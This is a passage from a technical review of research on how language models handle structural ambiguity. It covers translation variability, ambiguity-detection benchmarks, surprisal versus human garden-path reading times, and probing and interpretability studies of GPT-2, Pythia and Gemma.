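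One example translates word for word as roughly "protect owner's cat". The particle that corresponds to "'s" can also mark a relative clause, so the phrase can mean either "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner". The table shows the percentage of translations with each meaning, before and after instruction tuning. Some rows add up to less than 100 because the count leaves out poor translations and other meanings.

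| Model | Before: cat protects owner | Before: protect the cat | After: cat protects owner | After: protect the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 42 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 86 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 46 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 86 | 0 | 100 |

Each of the four tuned models gave only one meaning, but they didn't agree on which one. Someone who tested a single tuned model might conclude that the phrase has an obvious reading.

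To measure this across the whole dataset, Mo and colleagues grouped the translations by meaning and calculated their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of translations in each group. Entropy is zero when all the translations mean the same thing, and 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when they split evenly between two meanings. Ambiguous sentences had higher average entropy than similar unambiguous ones in every model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 1.61 for ambiguous sentences and 1.31 for unambiguous ones before tuning, and 0.44 and 0.38 after.

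Mo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models overconfident about ambiguous sentences. But tuning also reduced the variety of translations for unambiguous sentences. In four of the five models with both tuned and untuned versions, the percentage by which entropy was higher for ambiguous sentences than for unambiguous ones grew after tuning. Tuning therefore seems to make all of a model's output less varied, much as sampling only the most likely words does. An ambiguous sentence's second reading may still affect the model's probabilities even if it never appears in 50 translations.

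### Asking whether a sentence is ambiguous

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 examples that is the best-known early test of whether models recognise ambiguity. An item counts as ambiguous if its readings lead to different conclusions. For instance, "There will be more interesting seminars" can mean that there will be a greater number of interesting seminars or that the seminars will be more interesting. Human judges accepted GPT-4's explanations of the readings in 32% of cases, compared with about 90% for the explanations in the dataset.

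GPT-4 also contradicted itself. For 76% of pairs of readings, it accepted that the sentence might have either meaning, that it could only have the first, and that it could only have the second. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they provide little evidence about structural ambiguity, since only about 9% of the ambiguous items in a sample were structural.

Later tests focus on structure, but their scores are hard to interpret. *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023), since updated to cover newer models, used 30 new sentences such as "Eliza wanted her cast out". Eliza may want a plaster cast removed or a woman expelled. All four models nearly always answered that the sentence was ambiguous. But every sentence in the test was ambiguous, so a model could get full marks by always answering "yes".

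The models also had to draw a tree for each reading, which is much harder to get right by luck. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, drew correct trees for 63% of the sentences, and none of the other three got more than 33%. The trees had to follow a particular linguistic theory and be written in specialised drawing code, so a wrong tree might mean only that the model handled the notation badly. Notation can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 also got the two readings of Eliza's sentence wrong when it explained them in words. The test is also old now.

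*Trick or Neat* (2025) does include sentences labelled unambiguous. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues swapped words in eight structurally ambiguous sentences, such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope", to create 1,097 versions. They asked four models with about 7 billion parameters whether each version was ambiguous, using eight prompts. Average accuracy was 36% for Mistral, 44% for Qwen-2.5, 46% for Llama-3 and 53% for Gemma. Gemma scored highest by answering "yes" to almost everything.

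The labels are a problem, though. Karamolegkou and colleagues count "The man saw the woman with the book" as unambiguous because nobody uses a book to see. It has the same two structures as the sentence about the telescope, but one of its readings is implausible. A linguist who judged structure alone would call all 1,097 versions ambiguous and score about 51%, slightly less than Gemma.

This doesn't account for the other three models' results, since they scored below 51%. Most of the models did worst on the versions with a random or rhyming word, such as "gyroscope". Perhaps they answered that these sentences were ambiguous because the wording seemed odd or unclear.

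Mo and colleagues found this kind of confusion in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. In one case, the model rated a sentence about believing scientific evidence as the more ambiguous of two because people may disagree about what counts as scientific evidence, which makes the sentence vague but doesn't give it a second structure. In another, it listed both readings of a phrase that means either "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery", but then answered that the phrase was unambiguous because the first reading was more natural. That answer addressed whether a reader would be in doubt rather than whether the phrase had two readings.

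Their dataset has 5,712 Chinese sentences and phrases, of which 42% count as ambiguous. The table compares the three tests with a model that always answers "yes":

| Test | Models' accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Beguš and colleagues | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Karamolegkou and colleagues | 36% to 53% | 51% |
| Mo and colleagues | 43% to 63% | 42% |

Only two of the twelve models scored above 58% on the Chinese test, which is the score from always answering "no". The models were also asked to pick the more ambiguous of two sentences, which rules out that strategy. They were right 51% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

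Step-by-step reasoning made the yes-or-no answers less one-sided and generally helped with the pairs, but the task remained hard. Mistaken labels may account for some of the errors. The model DeepSeek-R1 screened the sentences, and people reviewed those it flagged as ambiguous, so any ambiguous sentences it missed may have stayed in the dataset labeled as unambiguous.

### Why resolving and reporting can come apart

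Continuing a text and describing it are different tasks. After "Even though the band left the party went", a model only has to give high probabilities to words that fit the remaining structure, and it doesn't need any record that another structure was possible a word earlier. To say whether a sentence is ambiguous, it has to find at least two readings, decide whether the less likely one counts, and answer "yes" or "no". A model could fail at any of these steps and still continue the sentence correctly under either reading. Ordinary text gives a model constant practice in continuing sentences but very little in listing their readings.

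In a related study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared the probabilities that 21 models gave to pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with the models' answers to questions about the same pairs. Both methods were fairly accurate, but they agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa was around 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

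A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models. Song and colleagues therefore conclude that the answers draw on different knowledge from the probabilities. They didn't ask about ambiguity, but if models can't report their own preferences about grammar, they may also be unable to report how they weigh two readings.

AmbiEnt offers a more direct example. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 continuations of each unambiguous rewrite of a sentence and measured how much less likely they were after the original. The loss for a rewrite is the average of

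log P(continuation | rewrite) − log P(continuation | original)

A model passed an item if the loss was smaller for every genuine reading than for a distractor, a copy of the sentence with one noun replaced. FLAN-T5 passed 81% of the items, compared with 33% for guessing, although judges accepted none of its written explanations. This suggests that it could use readings it couldn't describe. But the distractors were rather easy, because if "library" replaces "school", the continuations will tend to be about libraries, and a model could reject them by topic alone.

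In *Trick or Neat*, probes of the models' internal activity distinguished the ambiguous sentences from the others much better than the models' answers did.

Conversely, a model may report an ambiguity correctly without being able to use both readings. The simplest cause is a tendency to answer "yes". Another is familiarity, because sentences about a man, a woman and a telescope appear in many textbooks. Karamolegkou and colleagues saw signs of this familiarity when they replaced "telescope" with a synonym and asked for explanations. Models sometimes repeated the explanation for the original sentence.

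A model can also give two acceptable interpretations without identifying the source of the ambiguity. For "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT repeated the sentence twice, adding once that he therefore follows his dreams and once that he doesn't. Liu and colleagues accept that each addition forces one of the readings. But ChatGPT didn't explain that "to follow his own dreams" may be either the advice or his reason for ignoring it.

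The better measure depends on what one wants to know. Hu and Levy warned in 2023 that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Pasternak adds that the answers may also be informative, and loosely compares the probabilities to speaking and the answers to understanding. On this view, a large model might rarely write a sentence like the one about the householder but still interpret it correctly. Asking such a model whom the householder had arranged to pay would help check this.

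Tests of whether models detect ambiguity could also use number agreement instead of plausibility to make sentences unambiguous. In "the nephew of the teachers that was divorced", "was" can only agree with "nephew", so the phrase has one structure regardless of which reading is more plausible. A model that labels both this phrase and the version with "teacher" ambiguous is probably biased towards "yes". If it labels neither ambiguous but its translations of the "teacher" version vary between the two readings, it can use both readings without reporting them.

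## Comparisons with human difficulty on garden-path sentences

Garden-path sentences are a demanding test of whether a model's surprisal predicts how much effort a sentence takes people to read, because people slow down so much at the disambiguating word. Sampled text and direct questions don't test this, since they show only which reading a model produces or reports.

Most of the research uses three constructions. These examples come from the benchmark that Huang and colleagues built, and the material in brackets removes the ambiguity:

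| Construction | Example | Reading that people prefer at first | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb or reduced relative | The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm | The girl gave food to the lamb | Someone gave the girl lamb to eat |
| Noun or clause as complement | The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm | The girl located the lamb | The girl learned something about the lamb |
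| Object or no object | When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm | The girl attacked the lamb | The lamb stayed calm during an attack by the girl |

These sentences share features with both the grammaticality tests and the ambiguous relative clauses. Up to the word "lamb", both readings are valid, so a model can only prefer one to the other, as it does with the nephew and the teacher. "Remained" then rules one reading out, which leaves a single correct answer. A garden-path sentence can therefore show both how strongly a reader favoured the wrong structure and whether the reader recovered from it.

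### Milliseconds per bit

In its strong form, surprisal theory holds that the time a word takes to read rises in proportion to its surprisal, whatever the source of the surprise. Three extra bits should cost the same whether the word is rare or belongs to a rare structure. This makes the theory testable:

1. People read garden-path sentences mixed with ordinary ones.
2. Using only the ordinary sentences, the researchers estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds, after allowing for a word's length, frequency and position.
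3. They multiply this figure by the extra surprisal that a model gives the disambiguating word in the ambiguous version.
4. They compare the result with how much people actually slowed down.

As a formula:

predicted slowdown = milliseconds per bit × (surprisal in the ambiguous version − surprisal in the unambiguous version)

The estimates also include the surprisal of the previous two words, because people often slow down a word or two after the one that caused the difficulty.

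This method comes from van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), who applied it to LSTMs and the same three constructions. The LSTMs correctly predicted that people would slow down, but greatly underestimated the slowdown. They also failed to predict which constructions would be hardest. That second result was uncertain because the human data came from two sets of only 73 and 224 people, and different people had read each construction.

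Huang and colleagues collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people, each of whom read all three constructions. They wrote 24 matched sets of sentences, so that the same words follow the ambiguity in every construction, and obtained 220 to 440 readings of each item. They took surprisal from an LSTM and GPT-2.

In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey and colleagues give a simplified calculation for reduced relatives. GPT-2's surprisal over the disambiguating word and the next two words was about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version. Each bit added about 2 milliseconds of reading time in ordinary sentences, so the predicted slowdown is 4 × 2 = 8 milliseconds. People slowed down by more than 300 milliseconds, nearly 40 times as much.

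At 2 milliseconds per bit, a slowdown of 300 milliseconds needs 150 bits of extra surprisal, compared with GPT-2's 4. If "remained" is impossible under the wrong reading, the extra surprisal is the negative logarithm of the weight on the correct one. 4 bits would then correspond to a weight of 1/16, which seems reasonable for a rare structure, but 150 bits would correspond to about 1 in 10⁴⁵, which no reader's experience of English could justify.

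Raising the conversion rate doesn't help either. A rate of 75 milliseconds per bit would fit the reduced relatives, but an ordinary word with a probability of 1/1,000 would then take about 750 milliseconds longer than a fully predictable one. No single rate could correct the models' order of difficulty, which the larger dataset confirmed was wrong. People slowed down most for reduced relatives, then for the sentences with no object, and least for those with a clause as a complement. The versions of GPT-2 that Yoshida and colleagues tested on the same data ranked the sentences with no object as hardest.

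The same conversion suggests that reading times are a poor way to check the size of a model's attachment preference. The English LSTMs of Davis and van Schijndel had a score of 0.77, which converts to a predicted reading-time difference of about 2 milliseconds. If individual reading times have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 milliseconds even with 8,000 readings of each version. Reading times can still show the direction of a human preference if people slow down more than surprisal predicts.

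### Giving syntax more weight

Language models might underestimate these effects because they give too little weight to structure. They are trained to predict the exact word, but readers have to understand the sentence and may be more sensitive to an unexpected structure than to an unexpected word. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022) tests this by measuring the two kinds of surprise separately.

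They trained four LSTMs to predict the next word and to label each word by how it combines with its neighbours. For example, "gathered" gets one label in "the squirrels gathered a few acorns", where it has an object, and another in "the squirrels gathered near the tree", where it has none. The label's surprisal measures syntactic surprise. In "the newfound microbes", the word "microbes" is rare but a noun is expected, so its ordinary surprisal is high and its syntactic surprisal is low. In "girls trying to save up", "trying" starts a reduced relative clause, and both its ordinary and syntactic surprisal are high.

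Using separate rates for the two kinds of surprisal increased the predicted slowdowns by only about 2 to 4 milliseconds at the disambiguating word, leaving them at roughly a tenth of the human effects or less. The labels describe structure only in a limited way, and the LSTMs chose the right one only about 84% of the time. Better labels might add a few more milliseconds, but they are unlikely to add hundreds.

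### Limiting the number of parses

People may also be more surprised than language models because people consider fewer structures at once. A reader who has dropped the correct structure before reaching "remained" should find the word much more surprising than a model that still gives that structure some probability. Timkey and colleagues tested this idea with recurrent neural network grammars because researchers can limit how many parses, or syntactic analyses, these networks keep at each word.

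The researchers tried twelve limits from 1 to 1,000 parses. They trained twenty networks, using five random starting points for each combination of two bodies of text and two strategies for building parses. The networks were good parsers, with the best group averaging 0.92 out of 1 on a standard test, compared with 0.95 for the specialised parser that had labelled their training text.

Lowering the limit on the number of parses increased the predicted garden-path effect, which was largest with limits between 2 and 10. With a limit of 1,000, the correct reading was more often still available at the disambiguating word, which made that word less surprising.

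The effect was smallest with a single parse, although the hypothesis predicts that it should be largest there. Timkey and colleagues found that the parses were generally poor in both versions of the sentence, so "remained" was about as surprising with the words "who was" as without them. A person who keeps only one parse presumably keeps a better one, so this result is weak evidence about whether people consider one structure at a time.

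For ordinary sentences, by contrast, surprisal predicted reading times better as the number of parses grew, with little improvement beyond about 25. If people had a fixed limit on the number of parses, the same number should give the best predictions for both kinds of sentence.

Two further conditions set bounds on the effect any limit could have. In the forced wrong-reading condition, the researchers took up to 1,000 parses of "The girl fed the lamb", discarded those that treated "fed" as part of a relative clause, and computed the surprisal of "remained" from the rest. In the opposite condition, they ensured that the correct reading was available by parsing an unambiguous sentence with the same structure, such as one with "given" in place of the ambiguous verb, and then putting the original verb back into the parses.

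As expected, forcing the wrong reading produced larger effects than guaranteeing the correct one. But even the larger effects were far smaller than the human ones in all three constructions. The number of parses therefore can't explain the gap, because limiting it can at most remove the correct reading.

The networks' surprisal was too low even then because they still gave "remained" some probability under a reading that makes it ungrammatical. If the word has a probability of 1/100 in the unambiguous version and 1/10,000 under the wrong reading, the difference in surprisal is 6.6 bits, or 13 milliseconds at 2 milliseconds per bit. A network that gave ungrammatical words less probability would predict a larger effect, so the upper bound applies to these networks and not to every possible one. But if a network gave them no probability at all, the surprisal would be infinite and could not be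 converted into a reading time at any rate.

### Reanalysis and rereading

Timkey and colleagues conclude that people probably do more than predict words. The usual candidate is reanalysis, in which readers commit to one or a few structures and start a separate, slow repair process when a word fits none of them. Surprisal might then account for ordinary reading, and a sudden jump in surprisal might signal that repair is needed.

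Average reading times don't show whether every reader slowed down a little or some slowed down a lot. If a fifth of readers stopped for 1.5 seconds to work out the sentence and the rest read at their normal speed, the average slowdown would be 300 milliseconds. Self-paced reading also prevents people from going back to earlier words.

*Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* avoids both problems. Timkey and colleagues showed people whole sentences, analysed the eye movements of 368 of them, and separated the times when readers moved forward from a word from the times when they looked back. When readers moved forward from the disambiguating word, surprisal predicted the extra time on that word fairly well. But it greatly underestimated how often they looked back, and it couldn't account for the time they then spent rereading. The pattern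 was the same across all 409 surprisal estimates, so the choice of language model is unlikely to explain it.

This is the best evidence so far for a separate repair process, but sorting the occasions by eye movement makes it harder to interpret. Readers would tend to move forward if they happened to have the correct structure in mind and go back if they had the wrong one. Surprisal may therefore succeed on the forward movements partly because few of those readers needed to repair anything.

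The case for reanalysis is also mostly indirect, since it rests on the failure of surprisal. Arehalli and colleagues point out that existing theories of reanalysis seldom predict how many milliseconds a repair takes. Until they do, nobody can check whether they predict the size and order of the three effects better than surprisal does.

### A network trained to be surprised

Yoshida and colleagues question whether surprisal has failed. Earlier studies used language models without further training, and a different model might have more human-like expectations. Yoshida and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on the garden-path sentences from Huang and colleagues' benchmark until its surprisal predicted the human reading times. They added a penalty to keep the training from fitting those times simply by changing the number of milliseconds per bit.

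They repeated the training 23 times, each time holding out one pair of sentences from each construction for testing. The training sentences shared neither the ambiguous verbs nor the words around the disambiguation with the test sentences. The table gives the share of the human slowdown that GPT-2 small predicted at the word after the disambiguating one:

| Construction | Before training | After training |
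|---|---|---|
| Main verb or reduced relative | 7% | 73% |
| Noun or clause as complement | 19% | 83% |
| Object or no object | 15% | 73% |

The trained network also ranked the constructions by difficulty in the same order as human readers, and it predicted reading times for ordinary text better than before. Training on reduced relatives alone raised the predicted slowdown from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for sentences with a clause as complement and from 18.1 to 48.9 milliseconds for those with no object, so the network had evidently learned something more general than a list of difficult sentences.

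These results disprove the claim that no language model's surprisal can match human garden-path effects, but they don't show that people's expectations resemble the trained network's. Its perplexity on one collection of stories rose from 53 to 80, which means its predictions became worse by an average of about 0.6 bits per word piece. People may well predict text less accurately than GPT-2. But the network could also have learned to include the difficulty of repairing a misreading in its surprisal, which would then no longer measure expectation alone.

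The eye-tracking data could help decide between these explanations. Ordinary surprisal predicts reading times fairly well when the eyes move forward, so a network with far higher surprisal should overestimate them. No published study seems to have tested this.

Yoshida and colleagues also checked whether their training could make networks reproduce arbitrary reading-time patterns. People take longer to read "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", and many researchers attribute this to memory instead of prediction. After similar training, the best network reproduced only 22% of the difference, and most of the networks became worse at predicting ordinary reading times. This suggests that the training cannot produce just any pattern, but the comparison was not quite equal because this test left out the surprisal of the preceding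 words.

The broader worry is that a theory which allows any probabilities from any kind of training can't be proven wrong. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes a similar complaint in its title. Yoshida and colleagues suggest either restricting the training, for example to natural text in amounts a person might encounter, or requiring evidence that the brain represents the competing structures. Under the first restriction, the models tested so far have failed.

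### Questions, paraphrases and pictures

Reading times measure effort, but a reader can put effort into a sentence and still misunderstand it. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, therefore asked people and models what the sentences meant. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", they asked "Did the man hunt the deer?". They counted "no" as correct, because "the deer" is the subject of "ran" and "hunted" has no object.

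They compared three possible sources of difficulty:

- **Structure.** "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" has the same meaning without the garden path.
- **Plausibility.** In "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods", the noun is an unlikely object.
- **The verb.** In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", "washed" without an object means that the boy washed himself, whereas hunting always implies something hunted.

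Each person saw one sentence, a word at a time, and had five seconds to answer one question. Ten people answered each of the 456 combinations of sentence and question. They were right 95.4% of the time on simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" but only 37.0% of the time on questions about the misreading. All three factors mattered, and plausibility mattered more than structure.

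The 37% includes the reordered sentences, which have no garden path, so it does not measure garden-path errors alone. A later report on the same human data found that, for plausible sentences with verbs like "hunt", people answered "no" 13.3% of the time after the garden-path version and 19.1% after the reordered one. The garden path therefore accounts for only about six percentage points. Most people say the man hunted the deer after reading either version, which is a sensible guess, though Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily".

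The sentences with "washed" are a better test because they do imply that the boy washed himself. The garden path had a clearer effect in these sentences, which is good evidence that people sometimes keep their initial misreading.

The models came from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. The best, o1-preview, averaged 78%. Like people, the models generally did worse with garden-path structures and plausible objects. Larger models matched people more closely on which individual sentences were difficult. Larger models also know more about what usually happens, so part of this similarity may come from good guesses about hunters and deer rather than from mistakes about structure.

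Paraphrasing leaves less room for such guesses. Amouyal and colleagues asked the models to split each sentence into two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." An answer failed if "deer" appeared in the same sentence as "hunted". Nearly all the models succeeded more than 90% of the time on the reordered sentences, but every model did worse on the garden-path ones. Since the two versions mean the same thing, the structure must have caused the difference. The probability a model assigned to "no" also helped predict whether it would paraphrase the same sentence correctly, so the two tests partly measure the same thing.

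The researchers also had DALL-E 3 draw the sentences. For "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", it drew a boy washing a dog, but it drew the reordered sentence correctly. Such misreadings were more common for garden-path sentences and when the noun was a plausible object of the verb. Pictures are weaker evidence than paraphrases, because an artist drawing a man hunting must show him hunting something, and if the sentence also mentions a deer, the deer is the obvious choice.

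### Newer models

The same researchers tested 31 newer models in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on four types of garden-path sentence and 93.7% on three other difficult structures, such as clauses nested inside one another. People averaged 25.8% on the garden-path sentences and 32.4% on the other structures. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 did better on the other structures because they strain working memory, which models have plenty of, whereas garden-path sentences require the reader to discard a wrong interpretation.

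The separate results give a different impression. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with "no" as the correct answer to every question:

| Sentence and question | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5, unambiguous version | GPT-5, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
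| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | 18.5 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7 | 65 | 98 | 94 |

For sentences like the one about the deer, GPT-5 scored slightly lower without the garden path than with it, so the garden path can't explain its low score. Sentences like the one about the policeman have a similar problem, since someone who saw that the lights were off probably did see the lights. The other two types have clearer answers, and GPT-5 scored 35 and 33 percentage points lower on them with the garden path than without it. At low effort, GPT-5 did misread some garden-path sentences, but the average of 46.8% makes this look more common than it was.

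More reasoning raised GPT-5's scores by 29 to 55 points. Some of this probably comes from reading the questions more strictly, because to answer "no" about the deer, the model has to ignore a sensible guess. Small models often got worse when they reasoned. The smallest DeepSeek model lost 24 to 33 points on each of the four types.

The researchers also describe a "sweet spot" in which, like people, a model does worse on the difficult sentence than on its simpler counterpart. Weaker models fail on both sentences, and stronger ones succeed on both. If this pattern holds, the best models of late 2026, which are well ahead of GPT-5, should resemble people less on these questions than some older models do.

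### Correct answers without human effort

A model can fully understand a garden-path sentence but still predict poorly how hard people find it. Suppose the word "remained" is impossible under the wrong reading, and just before it one model gives the correct reading a probability of 1/16 while another gives it 1/1,000. The extra surprisal at that word is 4 bits for the first model and about 10 bits for the second. After reading the word, both models must assign all their probability to the correct reading, so they should give the same answer to any question about the sentence.

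The effort a person spends on a sentence also may not show whether they understood it. One reader may stop at "remained", work out the structure and answer correctly, while another reads on quickly and never notices that they misread the sentence. An average reading time can combine both cases.

Surprisal also measures only how unexpected a word was. A transformer does roughly as much computation for an expected word as for an unexpected one, and it can use all the earlier words without rereading them, so nothing in this process corresponds to a reader's pause. The length of a reasoning model's written reasoning might be a closer match because it can vary from sentence to sentence, but the studies of GPT-5 compared only accuracy.

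Better models may even predict reading effort less well. Of the three sizes of GPT-2 that Yoshida and colleagues tested, the smallest came closest to the human slowdowns before any extra training. Earlier work on ordinary text also found that surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well. A model that has learned how often rare structures occur assigns them lower surprisal, which helps it predict text but not human reading difficulty.

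The direction of a surprisal difference is therefore more useful than its size for testing which reading a model prefers. GPT-2 and people both find "remained" harder when "who was" is missing, which suggests that they favour the same reading beforehand. It is much harder to tell whether they favour it equally strongly, because the human slowdown probably includes the time people take to correct their first reading as well as the effect of how strongly they preferred it.

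## Evidence from models' internal representations

The direction of a surprisal difference shows which reading a model's output favours, but not why. In Davis and van Schijndel's experiments, a real attachment preference and a recency bias could produce the same score. They should look different inside the model, however, because a model with an attachment preference has to represent the attachment somewhere, while a model with a recency bias needs only the grammatical number of the last noun.

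### Probes and interventions

At each layer, a transformer represents each word piece as a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers train it on sentences that have already been parsed, without changing the language model, and then test the probe on new sentences.

The best-known design, by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, treats a parse as a set of distances. If "the nephew of the teacher that was divorced" has high attachment, "divorced" is one link away from "nephew" and two links away from "teacher". With low attachment, it is the other way round. The probe learns a matrix B that makes

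‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

where hᵢ is the list of numbers for word i. Joining all the words by the shortest available links then gives a tree.

A successful probe shows that a model's internal representations contain enough information to recover the parse, but not that the model uses this information. A powerful probe might do the parsing itself, using only the identities and positions of the words.

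A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information in its internal representations. The researcher changes those representations partway through the computation, lets the rest of the model run, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. This needs a control, such as an equally large change elsewhere, because disturbing almost any part of a network can affect its output.

### Parses read from GPT-2

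A left-to-right model never changes its representation of a word after reading it, so it is not obvious how it could revise a parse. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*. In "Even though the band left the party went on", the distance probe at first links "party" to "left" as its object. When the model reads "went", the probe measures a shorter distance from "party" to "went" than from "party" to "left". The tree is built from the shortest links, so it now connects these words through "went" and drops the old link.

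The distance method gives only one tree at a time, so Eisape and colleagues trained three probes that assign probabilities to the steps of a parser. One used distances, one was a small neural network that took the two words to be linked as input, and one could use all the earlier words. All three gave a parse a higher probability when the rest of the sentence fitted it. GPT-2 seemed to keep both readings open until the disambiguating word.

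The researchers then edited GPT-2's activity in small steps, each of which increased a probe's probability for a chosen parse. Edits based on the word-pair probe made continuations that fit the chosen parse more likely. The largest average effect was 3 nats. The paper equates this with a factor of 8, which would be correct for 3 bits, but 3 nats is a factor of about 20. Eisape and colleagues describe the effects overall as small.

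Edits based on the other two probes did not change GPT-2's behavior as expected, even though one of them, which used all the earlier words, had predicted the parser's steps better than the word-pair probe. A more accurate probe evidently doesn't always find the information the model uses.

### Features that drive garden-path continuations

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) started from the model's output and searched for the internal activity that influenced it. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at any one word. Most of their results come from Pythia-70m, a very small model.

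For a fragment such as "After the politician signed the bill", they subtracted the probability of "was" from the probability of a comma. A comma suggests that the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to this difference:

effect ≈ activation × change in the difference per unit of activation

This left 65 features for sentences like the one about the politician and 155 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song". Hanna and Mueller interpreted these features by hand. Most responded to a single word. One responded to "the" and influenced the model's preference, even though that word is not evidence for either reading. Some features in later layers responded to objects, to subjects of embedded clauses, or to places where a subordinate clause could end.

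To test the syntactic features, the researchers turned up the subject features at "bill", switched off the object features, and moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" to "signed". Pythia's preference switched to "was". A corresponding edit also reversed its preference in the guitarist sentences, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. This is good evidence that the preference depends partly on syntax. It also depends on word detectors, so a model can combine structure with shortcuts.

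The list of features is far from complete. Hanna and Mueller used a measure on which a score of 1 would mean that the selected features alone reproduce the model's preference. The score for the guitarist sentences was 0.20, so most of that preference must come from features they did not select. For the politician sentences it was 3.48, presumably because the missing features reduce the preference.

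Features for both readings were active at once. In both constructions, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average, which would be impossible if each fragment had activated features for only one reading. Timkey and colleagues could directly limit the number of parses in their grammar-based networks. In an ordinary model, this measure is about as close as one can get to counting parses. However, a feature that responds wherever a clause could end may show only that a reading is possible, not how much weight the model gives it.

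Hanna and Mueller also looked for signs of revision when a larger model, Gemma-2-2b, answered yes-or-no questions about the completed sentences. It answered 83% correctly for the guitarist construction and 71% for the politician one. If the model repaired its first reading, its answers should depend on the earlier syntactic features, whereas new syntactic features should appear if it reanalysed the sentence. They found neither pattern. The features behind the answers overlapped with the earlier ones by at most 0.2%, and many made "Yes" or "No" more likely, for example by responding to phrases like "Of course".

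A general push towards "Yes" can't explain 83% accuracy when half of the correct answers are "no". Something in Gemma must distinguish the questions, but the analysis did not find it. Hanna and Mueller accept that they can't rule out reanalysis. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) cites other research in which models' representations showed reanalysis at least sometimes.

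The choice of method may also affect the results. In tests on 50 garden-path sentences, *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the similarity between the sparse-autoencoder codes of different words varied sharply with the type of sentence, while part of another method's output hardly varied.

### Attention heads that track subjects

A part of a model can follow syntax closely and still have little influence on the output. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested this with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier words. Four heads in the small GPT-2 usually attend from a verb to its subject. The researchers gave the model sentences like "The flower by the bed is" and compared a continuation that suits the flower ("blooming") with one that suits the bed ("made").

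They put the result on a scale where 1 means that GPT-2 behaves as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 means that it behaves as if the bed were. The average was 0.94. It fell to 0.72 when they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed", so GPT-2 still mostly treated the flower as the subject. The drop was not significantly larger than when they did the same to four random heads, although a second measure, based on all possible next words, showed a larger effect for the subject heads.

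Information about the subject probably also reaches the output by other routes, so a head that links "divorced" to "teacher" would be weak evidence about what causes low attachment. Comparing "blooming" with "made" might still be useful in attachment tests because it doesn't depend on number agreement.

### The intrinsic dimension of ambiguous sentences

These studies used temporary ambiguities or sentences with only one structure. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, tested relative clauses whose attachment stays open. They built 10,880 triplets like this one:

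- The neighbor of the grandpa who paid a mortgage stood nearby (ambiguous)
- The child of the comrade who paid a mortgage stood nearby (low)
- The uncle of the child who paid a mortgage stood nearby (high)

They did not try to recover a parse. They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of representations varies. Dots on a crumpled sheet of paper are spread through three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to say where each one is on the sheet, so their intrinsic dimension is 2. The estimate uses the ratio r between each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In d dimensions,

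P(r > x) = x⁻ᵈ

In two dimensions, a quarter of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. In ten dimensions, only about one in a thousand do. The estimated dimension is the d that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances.

Baroni and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension at the end of each sentence, layer by layer, in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Ambiguous sentences generally had a slightly higher intrinsic dimension than low-attachment ones throughout the layers, while high- and low-attachment sentences barely differed. One explanation the researchers offer is that the models keep both interpretations open until the end.

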